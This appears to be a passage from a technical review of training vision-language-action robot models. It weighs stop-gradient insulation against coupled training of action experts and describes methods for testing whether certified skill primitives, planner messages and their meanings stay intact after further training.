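| | With action tokens | Without action tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled | −2 | −1 |
| Insulated | −1 | 0 |

With neither signal, w stays at 0, and no value of θ can make the expert respond to an obstacle. Either signal alone can start to correct this, so blocking the expert's gradient does much less harm when the backbone also learns action tokens.

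The example also shows why designers stop a newly added expert's gradients from reaching the backbone. If the expert's random starting weight is θ = −0.5, its gradient for w is 0.5, which opposes the token predictor's −1 and halves the backbone's first step. This conflict fades as θ improves, but in a real backbone such early updates could overwrite features that took a long time to learn.

### Evidence for insulation

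Driess and colleagues tested insulated training (the attention-layer stop-gradients described earlier) mainly on real robots. In one task, a robot arm had to open a kitchen drawer, put three objects inside and close it, in a place that was not in the model's training data. The insulated model scored higher than a coupled model that also learned action tokens, and it followed instructions better.

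The statistical evidence for this difference is modest. *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025), a summary by the researchers' company, Physical Intelligence, reports p-values of 0.049 for the drawer task and 0.083 for folding shirts. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. Each model had only ten attempts per task. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the coupled model in the drawer task trained on web data, which would have helped it follow instructions.

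The insulated model's advantage over π0, the company's earlier model, was much clearer, with p-values of 0.002 for folding shirts and below 0.001 for the drawer task. π0 also had trouble following instructions. When told to put a spoon in the container for dishes, it picked up a piece of trash instead. In a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance.

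That figure does not isolate the effect of the stop-gradient, because π0 also trained without action tokens or web data. A third model, π0-FAST, generates its movements as action tokens and has no action expert. It learned as quickly as the insulated model, so most of the gain in speed probably comes from the tokens. Adding the tokens increases the computation used in training by about 20%, but π0 would still need roughly six times as much computation in total as the insulated model.

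π0-FAST followed instructions well but was slow to act. It needed about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement, and it took twice as long as the insulated model to clear a table. Insulated training thus combines the learning speed of tokens with an action expert that is fast enough to control a robot.

A robot with a frozen backbone scored 0% at folding shirts and did poorly at the drawer task. Unlike the frozen primitives in the previous section, this backbone had learned only from web data, so its features lacked information about robot control.

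Driess and colleagues at Physical Intelligence cite the frozen backbone as evidence that a stop-gradient needs action tokens alongside it. But that backbone learned nothing during robot training, and they did not test one that kept learning from web data but received neither action tokens nor the expert's gradient.

### Web data as another form of protection

A backbone can also retain its knowledge if it continues training on web data. Driess and colleagues added image captions, questions about pictures and object-finding tasks to the robot training data, and with this mixture a coupled model could also follow instructions well. When they asked a mobile robot to put unfamiliar objects in a drawer, the web data improved performance more than the stop-gradient did. The stop-gradient helped significantly when the training mixture contained no web data.

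Web data did not remove every advantage of insulation. Driess and colleagues trained a general-purpose model on many kinds of robot, and even with web data, the coupled version completed less of the table-clearing task than the insulated one. When the experiment used only one kind of robot, the coupled model also performed well.

Insulation made little difference on public benchmarks. In the LIBERO simulations, an insulated model trained without the company's other robot data averaged 93.3% across the four suites, compared with 94.2% for π0. On DROID, a set of tasks with a real robot arm, the insulated model scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π0 scored 0.49 ± 0.09.

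In *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026) list stop-gradients as one of several ways to keep a backbone's ability to follow instructions. The others are freezing the backbone, using action tokens without a separate expert, and training in two phases, with the backbone learning tokens before an expert is added. They point out that freezing keeps the backbone and the expert from adapting to each other. A stop-gradient has a milder form of this drawback, because the expert can adapt to the backbone but not the other way around.

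### Evidence for coupling

Yu, Zhang and colleagues, at the company X Square Robot, reached the opposite conclusion about the stop-gradient. Their model, described in *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), has a backbone with 3 billion parameters that learns from three losses:

L = L_flow + 0.01 · L_tokens + 0.01 · L_language

L_flow is the action expert's loss, L_tokens measures errors in predicting action tokens, and L_language measures errors in predicting text about images. After early training, L_flow accounts for about 5% of the backbone's updates, and most of the rest comes from the other two losses.

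Yu and colleagues trained four versions for 70,000 steps and tested them on five tasks with real robots. They awarded points for each completed stage of a task, so the scores include partial successes:

| Version | Action tokens | Expert's loss reaches backbone | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | Yes | Yes | 57.0% |
| Insulated, then coupled | Yes | Only later | 49.6% |
| Coupled without tokens | No | Yes | 36.6% |
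| Insulated | Yes | No | 31.9% |

Blocking the gradient from the expert's loss lowered the score by 25 points, and the insulated version did worst on all five tasks. Its expert also ended training with a higher loss, so it had learned the demonstrated movements less accurately. All four versions scored about the same on questions about images, with the insulated one slightly ahead, so insulation protected very little knowledge in this experiment.

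The expert's loss has a surprisingly large effect for its 5% share of the updates. Yu and colleagues argue that action tokens are too coarse for precise control and that the expert's gradient supplies the missing detail. Suppose the tokens round every speed to the nearest 0.5. Speeds of 1.9 and 2.1 then have the same token, so the token loss doesn't train the backbone to distinguish them. The expert's gradient could be the only useful signal for a feature that separates these speeds, even if its average share across the whole backbone is small. The 5% figure also excludes early training, when the expert's share may have been larger.

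The full Wall-OSS model lost some general knowledge during its much longer training. Its accuracy on questions about everyday photographs fell from 59.2% to 44.2%, while its score for locating objects in robot camera images rose from 9.0% to 30.8% on the company's own test. Yu and colleagues did not train an insulated version at this scale, so the expert's gradient may not have caused the decline. In pilot runs, they found that predicting action tokens could itself lower image-understanding scores when the training data contained too few questions about robot scenes, which a stop-gradient at the action expert does not prevent.

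### A controlled comparison

π0 and Wall-OSS differ in data, tokens and training methods, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a stop-gradient. In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) independently varied whether the backbone learned to predict action tokens and whether the expert's loss could update it. One of the four resulting versions, which Driess and colleagues had not tested, did neither.

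The main experiments were about self-driving cars. A backbone with 2 billion parameters receives camera images and writes a short explanation of what the car should do. The action expert reads the backbone's features and outputs acceleration and steering for the next 6.4 seconds. All four versions learned from the same images, questions and written explanations.

Removing the token loss could easily have changed other parts of the training. For example, if the program averaged the language loss over fewer tokens, each remaining token would count for more. Hancock and colleagues kept the original divisor to prevent this. They also prevented the expert from reading the action tokens, which encode the same future movements it has to predict, so the tokens could help only by changing what the backbone learned.

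### Predicting a route and driving it

Hancock and colleagues first compared each model's predicted route with the one a human driver had taken. In this "open-loop" test, the predictions do not move the car. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual positions.

Without action tokens, coupled training reduced the error by about 26% on 1,434 ordinary examples and by 24% on 273 unusual ones. With tokens, coupled and insulated training gave similar results, and insulation was slightly better on the ordinary examples. This matches the small example above, where either signal could train the backbone to detect an obstacle.

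The researchers then tested the models in a driving simulator, running each version five times in each of 827 scenes and measuring the fraction of the route it completed. Coupling raised this fraction from 0.600 to 0.703 (about 17%) in models with tokens and from 0.425 to 0.601 (about 40%) in models without them. The coupled model without tokens did as well as the insulated model with them, and the model with both signals did best.

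Tokens therefore made up for the missing gradient in route prediction, but only partly in simulated driving. Hancock and colleagues do not establish why. One possible reason is that a simulated car has to continue from wherever its earlier decisions took it, so small errors can lead to situations that are rare in the recordings. Average prediction error on those recordings may not show how well a model recovers.

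### The order of training

In the experiments described so far, the backbone and the action expert trained together for 300,000 steps. Hancock and colleagues also tried training one of them alone for the first 100,000 steps. An expert that trains first no longer has random weights when its gradient reaches the backbone, which should reduce the early interference that insulation aims to prevent. A backbone that trains first gives the new expert better features from the start. The table shows the fraction of the route completed:

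| Training order | Insulated, tokens | Coupled, tokens | Insulated, no tokens | Coupled, no tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 0.600 | 0.703 | 0.425 | 0.601 |
| Backbone first | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.555 | 0.587 |
| Expert first | 0.597 | 0.625 | 0.538 | 0.604 |

Without tokens, coupling helped in every training order, but much less when one part trained first. With tokens, coupling lost its advantage when the backbone trained first. An insulated model benefits from this order, perhaps because its expert can learn from features already adapted to driving.

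The amount of training each part received varied across the three orders. The expert received about 145,000 updates when the two trained together, 197,000 when it trained first and 97,000 when the backbone trained first. Differences between rows may therefore reflect the amount of training as well as its order, but comparisons within a row do not have this problem.

Completing more of a route does not always mean driving more safely. The next table gives the percentage of runs with a collision that was the model's fault:

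| Training order | Insulated, tokens | Coupled, tokens | Insulated, no tokens | Coupled, no tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 8.7 | 9.0 | 18.7 | 12.7 |
| Backbone first | 7.6 | 11.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 |
| Expert first | 6.1 | 9.7 | 18.2 | 13.9 |

The insulated model with tokens had the lowest collision rate in every training order. When the backbone trained first, coupling left route completion almost unchanged but raised the collision rate from 7.6% to 11.7% and the share of runs in which the car left the road from 12.6% to 16.6%.

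Of the experiments' results, these collision rates come closest to a safety test. They do not show whether training preserved a limit, because no version started with an action expert that had passed a test. Without tokens, coupling lowered the collision rate in all three orders, so leaving the gradient path open does not consistently make driving more dangerous.

Hancock and colleagues also used a separate model to compare the written explanations with reference answers. With tokens and simultaneous training, about 65% passed on ordinary examples, whether or not the model was insulated. Without tokens, the pass rate was 56.6% with insulation and 63.5% with coupling. When one part trained first, the pass rate was slightly higher with insulation. Insulation therefore had no consistent benefit for language in this setting, although explanations of driving cover only a small part of a backbone's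 knowledge.

### Robot arms

The researchers repeated the experiment with two models for robot arms. One was their own version of π0.5, the successor to π0, and the other was MolmoAct2, an openly available model. They ran each version 50 times on each of three simulated tasks, which involved stacking blocks, putting food in a bowl and placing a sponge on a pan. The table gives the average score:

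| Version | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insulated, tokens | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| Coupled, tokens | 30.7% | 24.3% |
| Insulated, no tokens | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| Coupled, no tokens | 32.9% | 36.5% |

Coupling improved the score in every comparison, and insulation without tokens again did worst. Adding tokens to a coupled model lowered its score slightly for π0.5 and by 12 points for MolmoAct2, but a coupled driving model did better with tokens. The two signals can therefore interfere as well as overlap, and the experiments do not show when each happens.

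The scores count partial progress, and the robots rarely finished a task. In the sponge task, a robot earned a third of the points for moving its gripper to within 20 centimetres of the sponge. A score of 10% can therefore mean that the robot often approached the right object and did little else.

Stronger insulated models exist. The released version of MolmoAct2, which learned action tokens before its developers added the expert, scored 32.9% after brief extra training on similar data. A published π0.5 model scored 40.0% in another group's evaluation. Its developers trained it on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, while most of the robot data in Hancock and colleagues' version came from a 350-hour collection. Hancock and colleagues' results show how a stop-gradient affects otherwise similar models, but do not set an upper limit on what an insulated model can achieve.

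Each driving run took about 15,000 hours of processor time, so the researchers ran each version only once. Different random starting weights might give somewhat different results. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, because coupling without tokens beat insulation without tokens in three driving schedules and two robot-arm models. All the driving and manipulation was simulated.

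Two recent driving models, Qwen-Drive-1.0 and UniDriveVLA, block the expert's gradient and do not train the backbone on action tokens, according to Hancock and colleagues. When they tested this combination, it completed a smaller share of each route and task, on average, than any other setup they tried.

### Removing only the harmful part of a gradient

*AEGIS* (Singh, 2026) proposes blocking only the part of the expert's gradient that would damage what the backbone already knows. Before robot training, the method runs the backbone on 3,000 questions about images and records the mean and variance of each layer's features. During training, it calculates two gradients for each layer, g_task from the action expert's loss and g_anchor from a penalty on how far the layer's features have moved from the recorded statistics.

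If the dot product of the two gradients is negative, reducing the action loss would increase the penalty. The program then subtracts the conflicting component:

g = g_task − (g_task · g_anchor / ‖g_anchor‖²) · g_anchor

The rule leaves g_task unchanged unless its dot product with g_anchor is negative. Suppose g_anchor is (1, 0) and g_task is (−0.2, 1). Their dot product is −0.2, so the rule changes g_task to (0, 1). A small step using this gradient no longer increases the penalty, and the task still updates the second weight as before.

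In Singh's experiment, about half of the layers had a conflict at a typical step. Removing the conflicting components took away only 0.62% of the gradient's squared length on average. Singh measured what the backbone had retained with 5,000 questions about images that require outside knowledge:

| Training method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before robot training | 60.15% |
| Partial cut | 60.23% |
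| Stop-gradient with action tokens | 59.61% |
| Small added weight matrices, original weights frozen | 59.32% |
| Coupled, no restriction | 57.36% |

None of these methods used web data during robot training. Partially blocking the gradient preserved the backbone's score, and the action loss fell about as quickly as with unrestricted gradients. With a full stop-gradient, the action loss remained higher. The model's score on the questions also fell by half a point, presumably because the token loss was still changing its backbone.

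The partial cut increases training time by about 40% because it requires computing a second gradient. Singh estimates that mixing in web data would instead double the computation. But the experiment lasted only 1,500 steps, with eight examples per step. Singh measured forgetting and training loss but did not test whether a robot could complete any tasks, so the results don't show whether the method produces a better robot.

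A partial cut would not seal a primitive. Suppose an engineer applies the same rule to the fast primitive and penalizes movement away from its certified speed with ½(θ2 − 2)². At θ2 = 2, the penalty's gradient is zero, so the rule removes nothing and the task gradient of −2 raises the speed to 2.2. At the next step, the penalty's gradient is 0.2 and the task gradient is −1.8. Because there is only one weight, the rule now removes the whole task gradient. The speed stays at 2.2, so the rule limits further drift but does not return the primitive to its certified speed.

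Matching the mean and variance is also a weaker requirement than preserving behaviour. A primitive could keep the same average speed and spread of speeds while moving fast in situations where it used to slow down. The weaker requirement may be acceptable for a backbone's general knowledge, but a certificate usually depends on what the robot does in particular situations.

### Why the studies disagree

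Driess and colleagues varied the stop-gradient and the web data, but all their insulated models learned action tokens. Hancock and colleagues also varied the stop-gradient, along with the tokens, but trained all their models on images and language, so the two studies overlap only where the backbone trains on both action tokens and web data. Under these conditions, Driess and colleagues found insulation equal or better, while Hancock and colleagues usually found coupling better when the models had to act. Yu and colleagues found the largest advantage for coupling, under similar conditions.

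Part of the explanation may be that some tests depend on language more than others. The drawer and table-clearing tasks required the robot to select the right objects on command, so a model that ignored instructions would lose points. In Hancock and colleagues' robot-arm tests, each scene always came with the same instruction, so a robot could infer what to do from the scene alone. These tests could therefore miss damage to the robot's understanding of language, as could LIBERO's Object suite in *Wiring Matters*.

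Results also depend on the kind of action token. Yu and colleagues replaced FAST with tokens that a network had learned from both movements and images. In otherwise identical coupled training, this raised the average score on four real-robot tasks from 29.3% to 48.1%. With a difference this large, two studies that use different tokens could easily reach different conclusions about the value of a stop-gradient.

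Insulated experts may also need more training or better initial features. Yu and colleagues stopped training after 70,000 steps, when their insulated expert still had the higher loss. In the driving experiments, insulation with tokens matched coupling when the backbone was trained first. Driess and colleagues used far more varied robot data than Hancock and colleagues did, and this data may have taught their backbone enough about movement without the expert's gradient.

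Chance could explain some of the smaller differences, since the real-robot tests used about ten attempts per task and most comparisons rest on a single training run. It is less likely to explain the 25-point gap in the Wall-OSS experiment, which appeared on all five tasks. An experiment could separate the effect on language from the effect on movement by testing several instructions in the same scene and varying the stop-gradient, tokens and web data independently.

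## How to test whether a primitive has been changed or bypassed

After training a planner over a certified skill library, an engineer can use four tests to help determine whether the certificate still describes the robot. The first two inspect the program by checking gradients and comparing stored values. The other two run the primitive, first on old inputs and then on inputs chosen to break a limit.

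Suppose the fast primitive has a speed setting z, so that its speed is v = θ2 · z. The engineer certified that the speed never exceeds 2 when θ2 = 2 and z is between 0 and 1. The designer protects the weight by writing sg(θ2) in the task loss but forgets to bound z. As before, one training step raises z from 1 to 1.4, which raises the speed from 2 to 2.8.

### Checking gradients

The engineer computes the derivative of each loss with respect to each group of parameters, such as the primitive's weights, its embedding and its encoder. PyTorch's *torch.autograd.grad* returns these derivatives without adding them to the stored gradients, so the check does not affect the next update. In the example, the task loss has a gradient of −4 for z and none for θ2, so the primitive passes the check.

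A missing gradient is stronger evidence than a gradient of zero that a primitive is disconnected from the loss. By default, `torch.autograd.grad` raises an error if the loss does not depend on a parameter. With `allow_unused=True`, it returns `None` instead, which means that the computation graph had no path between the loss and the parameter in that batch. A zero can also occur when a path exists, as when hard selection multiplies an unselected primitive's output by 0. Setting `materialize_grads=True` hides this difference by replacing `None` with zero. If the program runs only the selected primitive, the others have no gradient until the planner selects them, so the check has to include a call to every skill.

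Each loss needs a separate check because gradients from different losses can cancel. Suppose θ2 receives a task gradient of −2, and the designer also penalizes large weights with ½θ2², which has a gradient of 2 at θ2 = 2. The total gradient is zero, so θ2 does not change. If a later task raises the target speed from 4 to 5, θ2 settles at 2.5.

The check can give a false positive, since a separate optimizer may never apply the gradient that the check detects. It also misses changes that need no current gradient, such as those from leftover momentum, weight decay or normalisation statistics.

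### Comparing stored values

To catch those changes, the engineer saves the relevant values before training and compares them with the values afterwards. These include everything the primitive's behaviour depends on, such as embeddings, codebooks and any shared encoder. In the example, θ2 is 2 both times, so the primitive passes this test too.

A loop over `parameters()` skips normalisation statistics because PyTorch does not count them as parameters, but `state_dict()` normally includes them.

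The comparison should require exact equality with the certified version. With a tolerance of 0.001 between successive checkpoints, an increase from 2 to 2.0006 would pass, and thousands of similar increases could add up undetected. But different values don't always mean different behaviour. If the skills share a network, doubling its weight and halving every entry in the embedding table leaves all the speeds unchanged.

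### Replaying old calls

An engineer can test whether a change matters by feeding recorded observations and skill calls to the old and new primitives and comparing their actions. Both versions need the same random noise, and the comparison should include when each skill stops.

If the recorded calls come from the original test, with z at 0, 0.5 and 1, both versions move at 0, 1 and 2. The primitive passes a third time. Adding calls from the trained planner reveals the problem, provided the engineer compares the speeds with the limit as well as with each other:

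| | Original call, z = 1 | Trained planner's call, z = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Old primitive | 2 | 2.8 |
| New primitive | 2 | 2.8 |

The rows match, so the primitive hasn't changed, and the excess speed comes from the planner's call. If θ2 had moved to 2.2 instead, the first column would contain 2 and 2.2.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) used a similar substitution to locate a fault in a hierarchical agent that pushes a block. When the frozen low-level planner received true future states from recorded data as its subgoals, it succeeded in 73.3% of attempts. This suggested that the high level's choice of subgoals was the main weakness.

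Replay keeps the observations fixed, so it cannot show where a different action would have led. It can also miss behaviour that depends on which skill ran before, like the punches that Rho and colleagues' boxing humanoid threw only when switching skills.

### Searching the permitted inputs

The strongest of the four tests, falsification, searches for any permitted input that takes the robot outside its tested limits. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes searches that use random optimization or reinforcement learning, and others that try to activate as much of the network as possible. Falsification scales better to realistic robots than formal proof does and requires fewer assumptions about the network.

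In the example, the search adjusts z to raise the speed. The derivative of v with respect to z is 2, so one step of size 0.1 from z = 1 reaches z = 1.2 and a speed of 2.4. The search needs no trained planner, so it could have found the missing bound before training began. If the program clips z to the tested range, the search cannot raise the speed above 2.

The search has to cover every input the program accepts, which may include inputs the engineer doesn't expect the planner to send. *SkillHarness* (2026) describes a system for walking robots in which each skill has a contract that lists its parameter bounds, among other conditions. An engineer can use these bounds to set the range of the search, as long as the program enforces them.

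A primitive may be unsafe even if testing finds no violation. If 300 random inputs all respect the limit, the engineer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such inputs break it, but a planner trained with a method like DSRL may find the ones that do. For a more demanding search, the engineer could train a second planner with a reward for breaking the limit.

The next table applies the tests to four of the changes discussed so far. The replay uses only the original calls. Both the replay and the search run the whole route from the planner to the motors, because they would otherwise miss a residual policy, which changes the action after it leaves the primitive.

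| Change | Gradient check | Stored values | Replay | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task gradient moves θ2 to 2.2 | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Running variance falls to 0.925 | Misses | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Residual policy adds 0.2 to the speed | Misses | Misses | Detects | Detects |
| Planner sends z = 1.4 | Misses | Misses | Misses | Detects |

A search can't replace the other tests, because it detects only violations of stated limits. If training lowered θ2 to 1.8, the search would find no violation, but the replay would show that the skill had become slower.

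### A low-level policy that ignores the plan

All of this matters less if the low-level policy makes little use of the planner's output. A policy that also receives the camera images and the instruction may learn to act on those alone. Limiting the robot's plans would then give an engineer almost no control over what it does.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, found this problem in a robot policy they adapted from π0.5. Its planner, a vision-language model, outputs up to seven waypoints, each with a target position (the endpoint), a gripper state and a duration of up to 32 control steps. An action expert with 300 million parameters turns each waypoint into movements. It receives the waypoint as extra tokens and also reads the planner's image and language features.

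They measured the influence of the plan in two ways. Sensitivity compares the effect of changing the endpoint with the effect of drawing new random noise:

S = median ‖π(q + δ; ε) − π(q; ε)‖ / median ‖π(q; ε′) − π(q; ε)‖

Here π is the action expert, q is the endpoint, δ is the change to it, and ε and ε′ are two draws of the noise. The images, instruction and robot state stay fixed. Utility is the difference in success rate between the intact plan and an erased one:

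U = success(plan) − success(erased plan)

To erase an endpoint, they replaced it with the robot's current position, which amounts to asking it to stay put.

Erasing the endpoint changed the actions only 0.6% as much as new noise did. For comparison, suppose new noise typically changes the fast primitive's speed by 0.1. Changing z from 1 to 0 changes the speed by 2, which is 20 times as much, so the sensitivity is 2,000%. At a sensitivity of 0.6%, the speed would change by 0.0006.

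The action expert did respond to other inputs. Swapping the main camera image changed the actions by 281% of the noise baseline, swapping the instruction by 158%, and adding four steps to the duration by 19%. On LIBERO's Long suite, the robot succeeded in 91.0% of 500 attempts, and erasing every endpoint did not lower the success rate. The plan went unused even though the action expert's gradient reached the planner's backbone during training, so an open gradient path doesn't ensure that a message influences behaviour.

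Xie and colleagues explain that the training loss doesn't force the expert to use the waypoint when the images and instruction already indicate what to do. An and colleagues give a similar explanation for the unused connection in their contact-prediction experiments. When the connection started at zero, it grew to only a few percent of the strength of the direct visual path, because the expert could already extract the same information from the images.

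### Making the plan matter

In one version, Xie and colleagues strengthened the signal by feeding the displacement from the current position to the endpoint into every layer of the expert. Sensitivity rose to 348%, but success fell to 15%, and the response to a changed image fell to 27% of its earlier level. The displacement is roughly the sum of the movements that the expert has to predict, so during training the expert learned to rely on it and stopped using the images to correct its movements.

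Their repair, called normalized goal modulation, keeps the connection to every layer but makes this shortcut harder to learn. The program divides the displacement by its typical size and passes it through a small network to get a signal r. It then adds g(t) · r to the conditioning input of each layer, where

g(t) = (t − 0.2) / 0.3, limited to between 0 and 1

and t falls from 1 to 0 as the expert turns noise into actions. The endpoint therefore guides the rough direction at the start of this process and has no influence through this route at the end, when the expert refines the movement. During training, the program also adds noise to the endpoint and hides it in 15% of cases. It does both to the original waypoint tokens as well, since the expert could otherwise read the exact endpoint there.

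| Version | Endpoint sensitivity | Success, intact plan | Drop after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint as extra tokens | 0.6% | 91.0% | 0 points |
| Displacement in every layer, unrestricted | 348% | 15% | 14 points |
| Normalized goal modulation | 42.6% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

With the repair, the expert kept 82% of its earlier response to changes in the image. Average success across LIBERO's four suites rose from 95.85% to 98.45%. Xie and colleagues trained each version once, and the unrestricted version used a slower planner than the other two, so the exact differences are uncertain.

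Although the repaired expert now uses the plan, it still completed 88.8% of the long tasks with every endpoint erased. This makes the robot robust to a bad plan, but it also means that limiting the endpoints would not reliably limit the robot's movements. To enforce a limit in a policy like this one, an engineer has to check or clip the actions themselves.

The same work also made planning faster by generating a whole waypoint in each pass through the backbone. On a real two-armed robot, the time per plan fell from 1,094 to 125 milliseconds, and the arms moved 66% of the time instead of 29%. With the repair, successes rose from 46 to 51 out of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

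### Messages that change their meaning

A low-level policy may also follow the planner's messages but interpret them differently after training. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas studied this problem in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021), using agents in which a planner (the "instructor") sends sentences to an "executor". If both learn from the task reward, their messages can take on meanings that conflict with the original ones, which is called semantic drift. This can happen because the reward depends on the action and not on the words.

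In their simplest case, the instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". The agents earn a reward of 1 if the executor pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square. Let p be the probability that the instructor names the correct button, and r the probability that the executor pushes the button named. If both shapes are equally common, the expected reward and its derivatives are

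J = p · r + (1 − p)(1 − r)

dJ/dp = 2r − 1

dJ/dr = 2p − 1

Jacob and colleagues proved that if p + r starts below 1, joint training ends with r = 0, so the executor always pushes the button that the message does not name. Suppose the executor initially obeys 60% of the time (r = 0.6) and the instructor names the correct button 30% of the time (p = 0.3). Because the instructor is usually wrong, dJ/dr is −0.4 and the executor learns to disobey. The agents end up earning a perfect reward, but with the meanings of the messages reversed.

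Freezing the executor prevents this. With r fixed at 0.6, dJ/dp is 0.2, so the instructor learns to name the correct button every time. But the expected reward then stops at 0.6, because the executor still makes mistakes.

Jacob and colleagues proposed training one executor with several instructors, each with its own task. Suppose a second task reverses the pairing of shapes and buttons, and both instructors start with the same probability of sending "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. If the first instructor names the correct button with probability p, the second does so with probability 1 − p, so their effects on the executor initially cancel. Each instructor first adapts to what the executor already does, and the messages keep their original meanings whenever r starts above one half.

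They then tested the idea in a strategy game, using agents that had first learned from 5,392 games between human teams and rule-based opponents. The instructor chose from 500 common human instructions, and the executor controlled the army. They trained these agents further with reinforcement learning on wins and losses, using either the original rules alone or three versions of the rules with a separate instructor for each.

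One experiment measured drift by ordering the executor to build a particular unit and recording which unit it built. The probabilities of building the wrong unit, summed over all unit types, came to 2.98 after training on one set of rules and 1.98 after training on three. The meaning of "swordman" shifted more than others, because spearmen were slightly stronger in the game and an executor that built them by mistake tended to do well. Both sums may include mistakes the executor was already making before reinforcement learning began, as well as drift.

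They also paired each executor with the original instructor, which had learned only from human games. The table shows the percentage of games won:

| Executor's training | With its own instructor | With the original instructor |
|---|---|---|
| One set of rules | 65.7 | 48.4 |
| Three sets of rules | 76.5 | 60.7 |
| One set, three times as long | 86.9 | 59.2 |
| Three sets, three times as long | 90.6 | 67.2 |

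The executors trained on three sets of rules did better with the original instructor, but they lost almost as many points from the swap as the others, so part of their advantage is that they played better. The original instructor was also a weaker strategist, which would lower the win rate even if no word had changed its meaning. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes another complication, that a well-trained planner and a well-trained controller can still fail together if the controller cannot execute the plans. For a skill library, the direct test of sending a known order and observing the action is easier to interpret than a swap.

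The question still matters because designers continue to train both levels together. *MATCH* (2026), a method for robots that follow navigation instructions, first trains its planner over a frozen executor, then updates both by reinforcement learning. A test of what each message does would have to be repeated after that last stage.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied a related effect in the written reasoning of single language models. They proved that training on example texts sets an upper limit on how far the reasoning can drift from ordinary language, but rewarding only correct final answers does not. In experiments with three small models, reward training made the reasoning of two of them harder for other models to follow. Copies of the same model trained with different random seeds also became worse at following one another's reasoning.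 The third model could already solve many of the problems and showed almost no drift. If planners behave similarly, a primitive that correctly interprets one planner's output may misinterpret the output of another planner from a repeat of the same training run.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to retest meanings. The method shows two agents the same events and asks each whether a term applies. It certifies the term only if a statistical upper bound on their rate of disagreement falls below a threshold, such as 5%. With 95% confidence and no disagreements, a term needs 52 comparisons to pass. In a simulation, disagreement on certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6% after one agent's meanings shifted. Retesting on new events removed the affected term, which brought disagreement back to about 2% but left a smaller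 shared vocabulary. An engineer could retest skill names similarly by comparing what the old and new primitives do when they receive each name.

### New sequences of unchanged skills

Reward can still change the robot's behaviour even when every blocked gradient is zero and every message keeps its meaning. The planner keeps learning, so the reward determines which primitives it chooses and in what order.

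Suppose the slow and fast primitives are frozen at speeds of 1 and 2, and a new task rewards the robot for shaking a tray. The planner learns to alternate between the two primitives. The speed never exceeds 2, but it changes abruptly by 1 at every switch, even though each primitive ran at a constant speed when tested alone. If the certificate also limits sudden changes in speed, the robot may violate it, and a search that tries one skill at a time will not find the problem.

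As with sequences of codes, there are usually too many sequences of skills to test them all. *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats each series of low-level actions as one high-level decision, and in simulation a series of 40 actions worked best for one of its planners. At that length, a task with 400 actions involves 10 decisions, so a planner with six skills could produce about 60 million different sequences.

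The contracts in *SkillHarness* offer some protection. They specify which commands may change during each phase of a manoeuvre, so the program can reject a switch at a dangerous moment regardless of how much reward the planner predicts.
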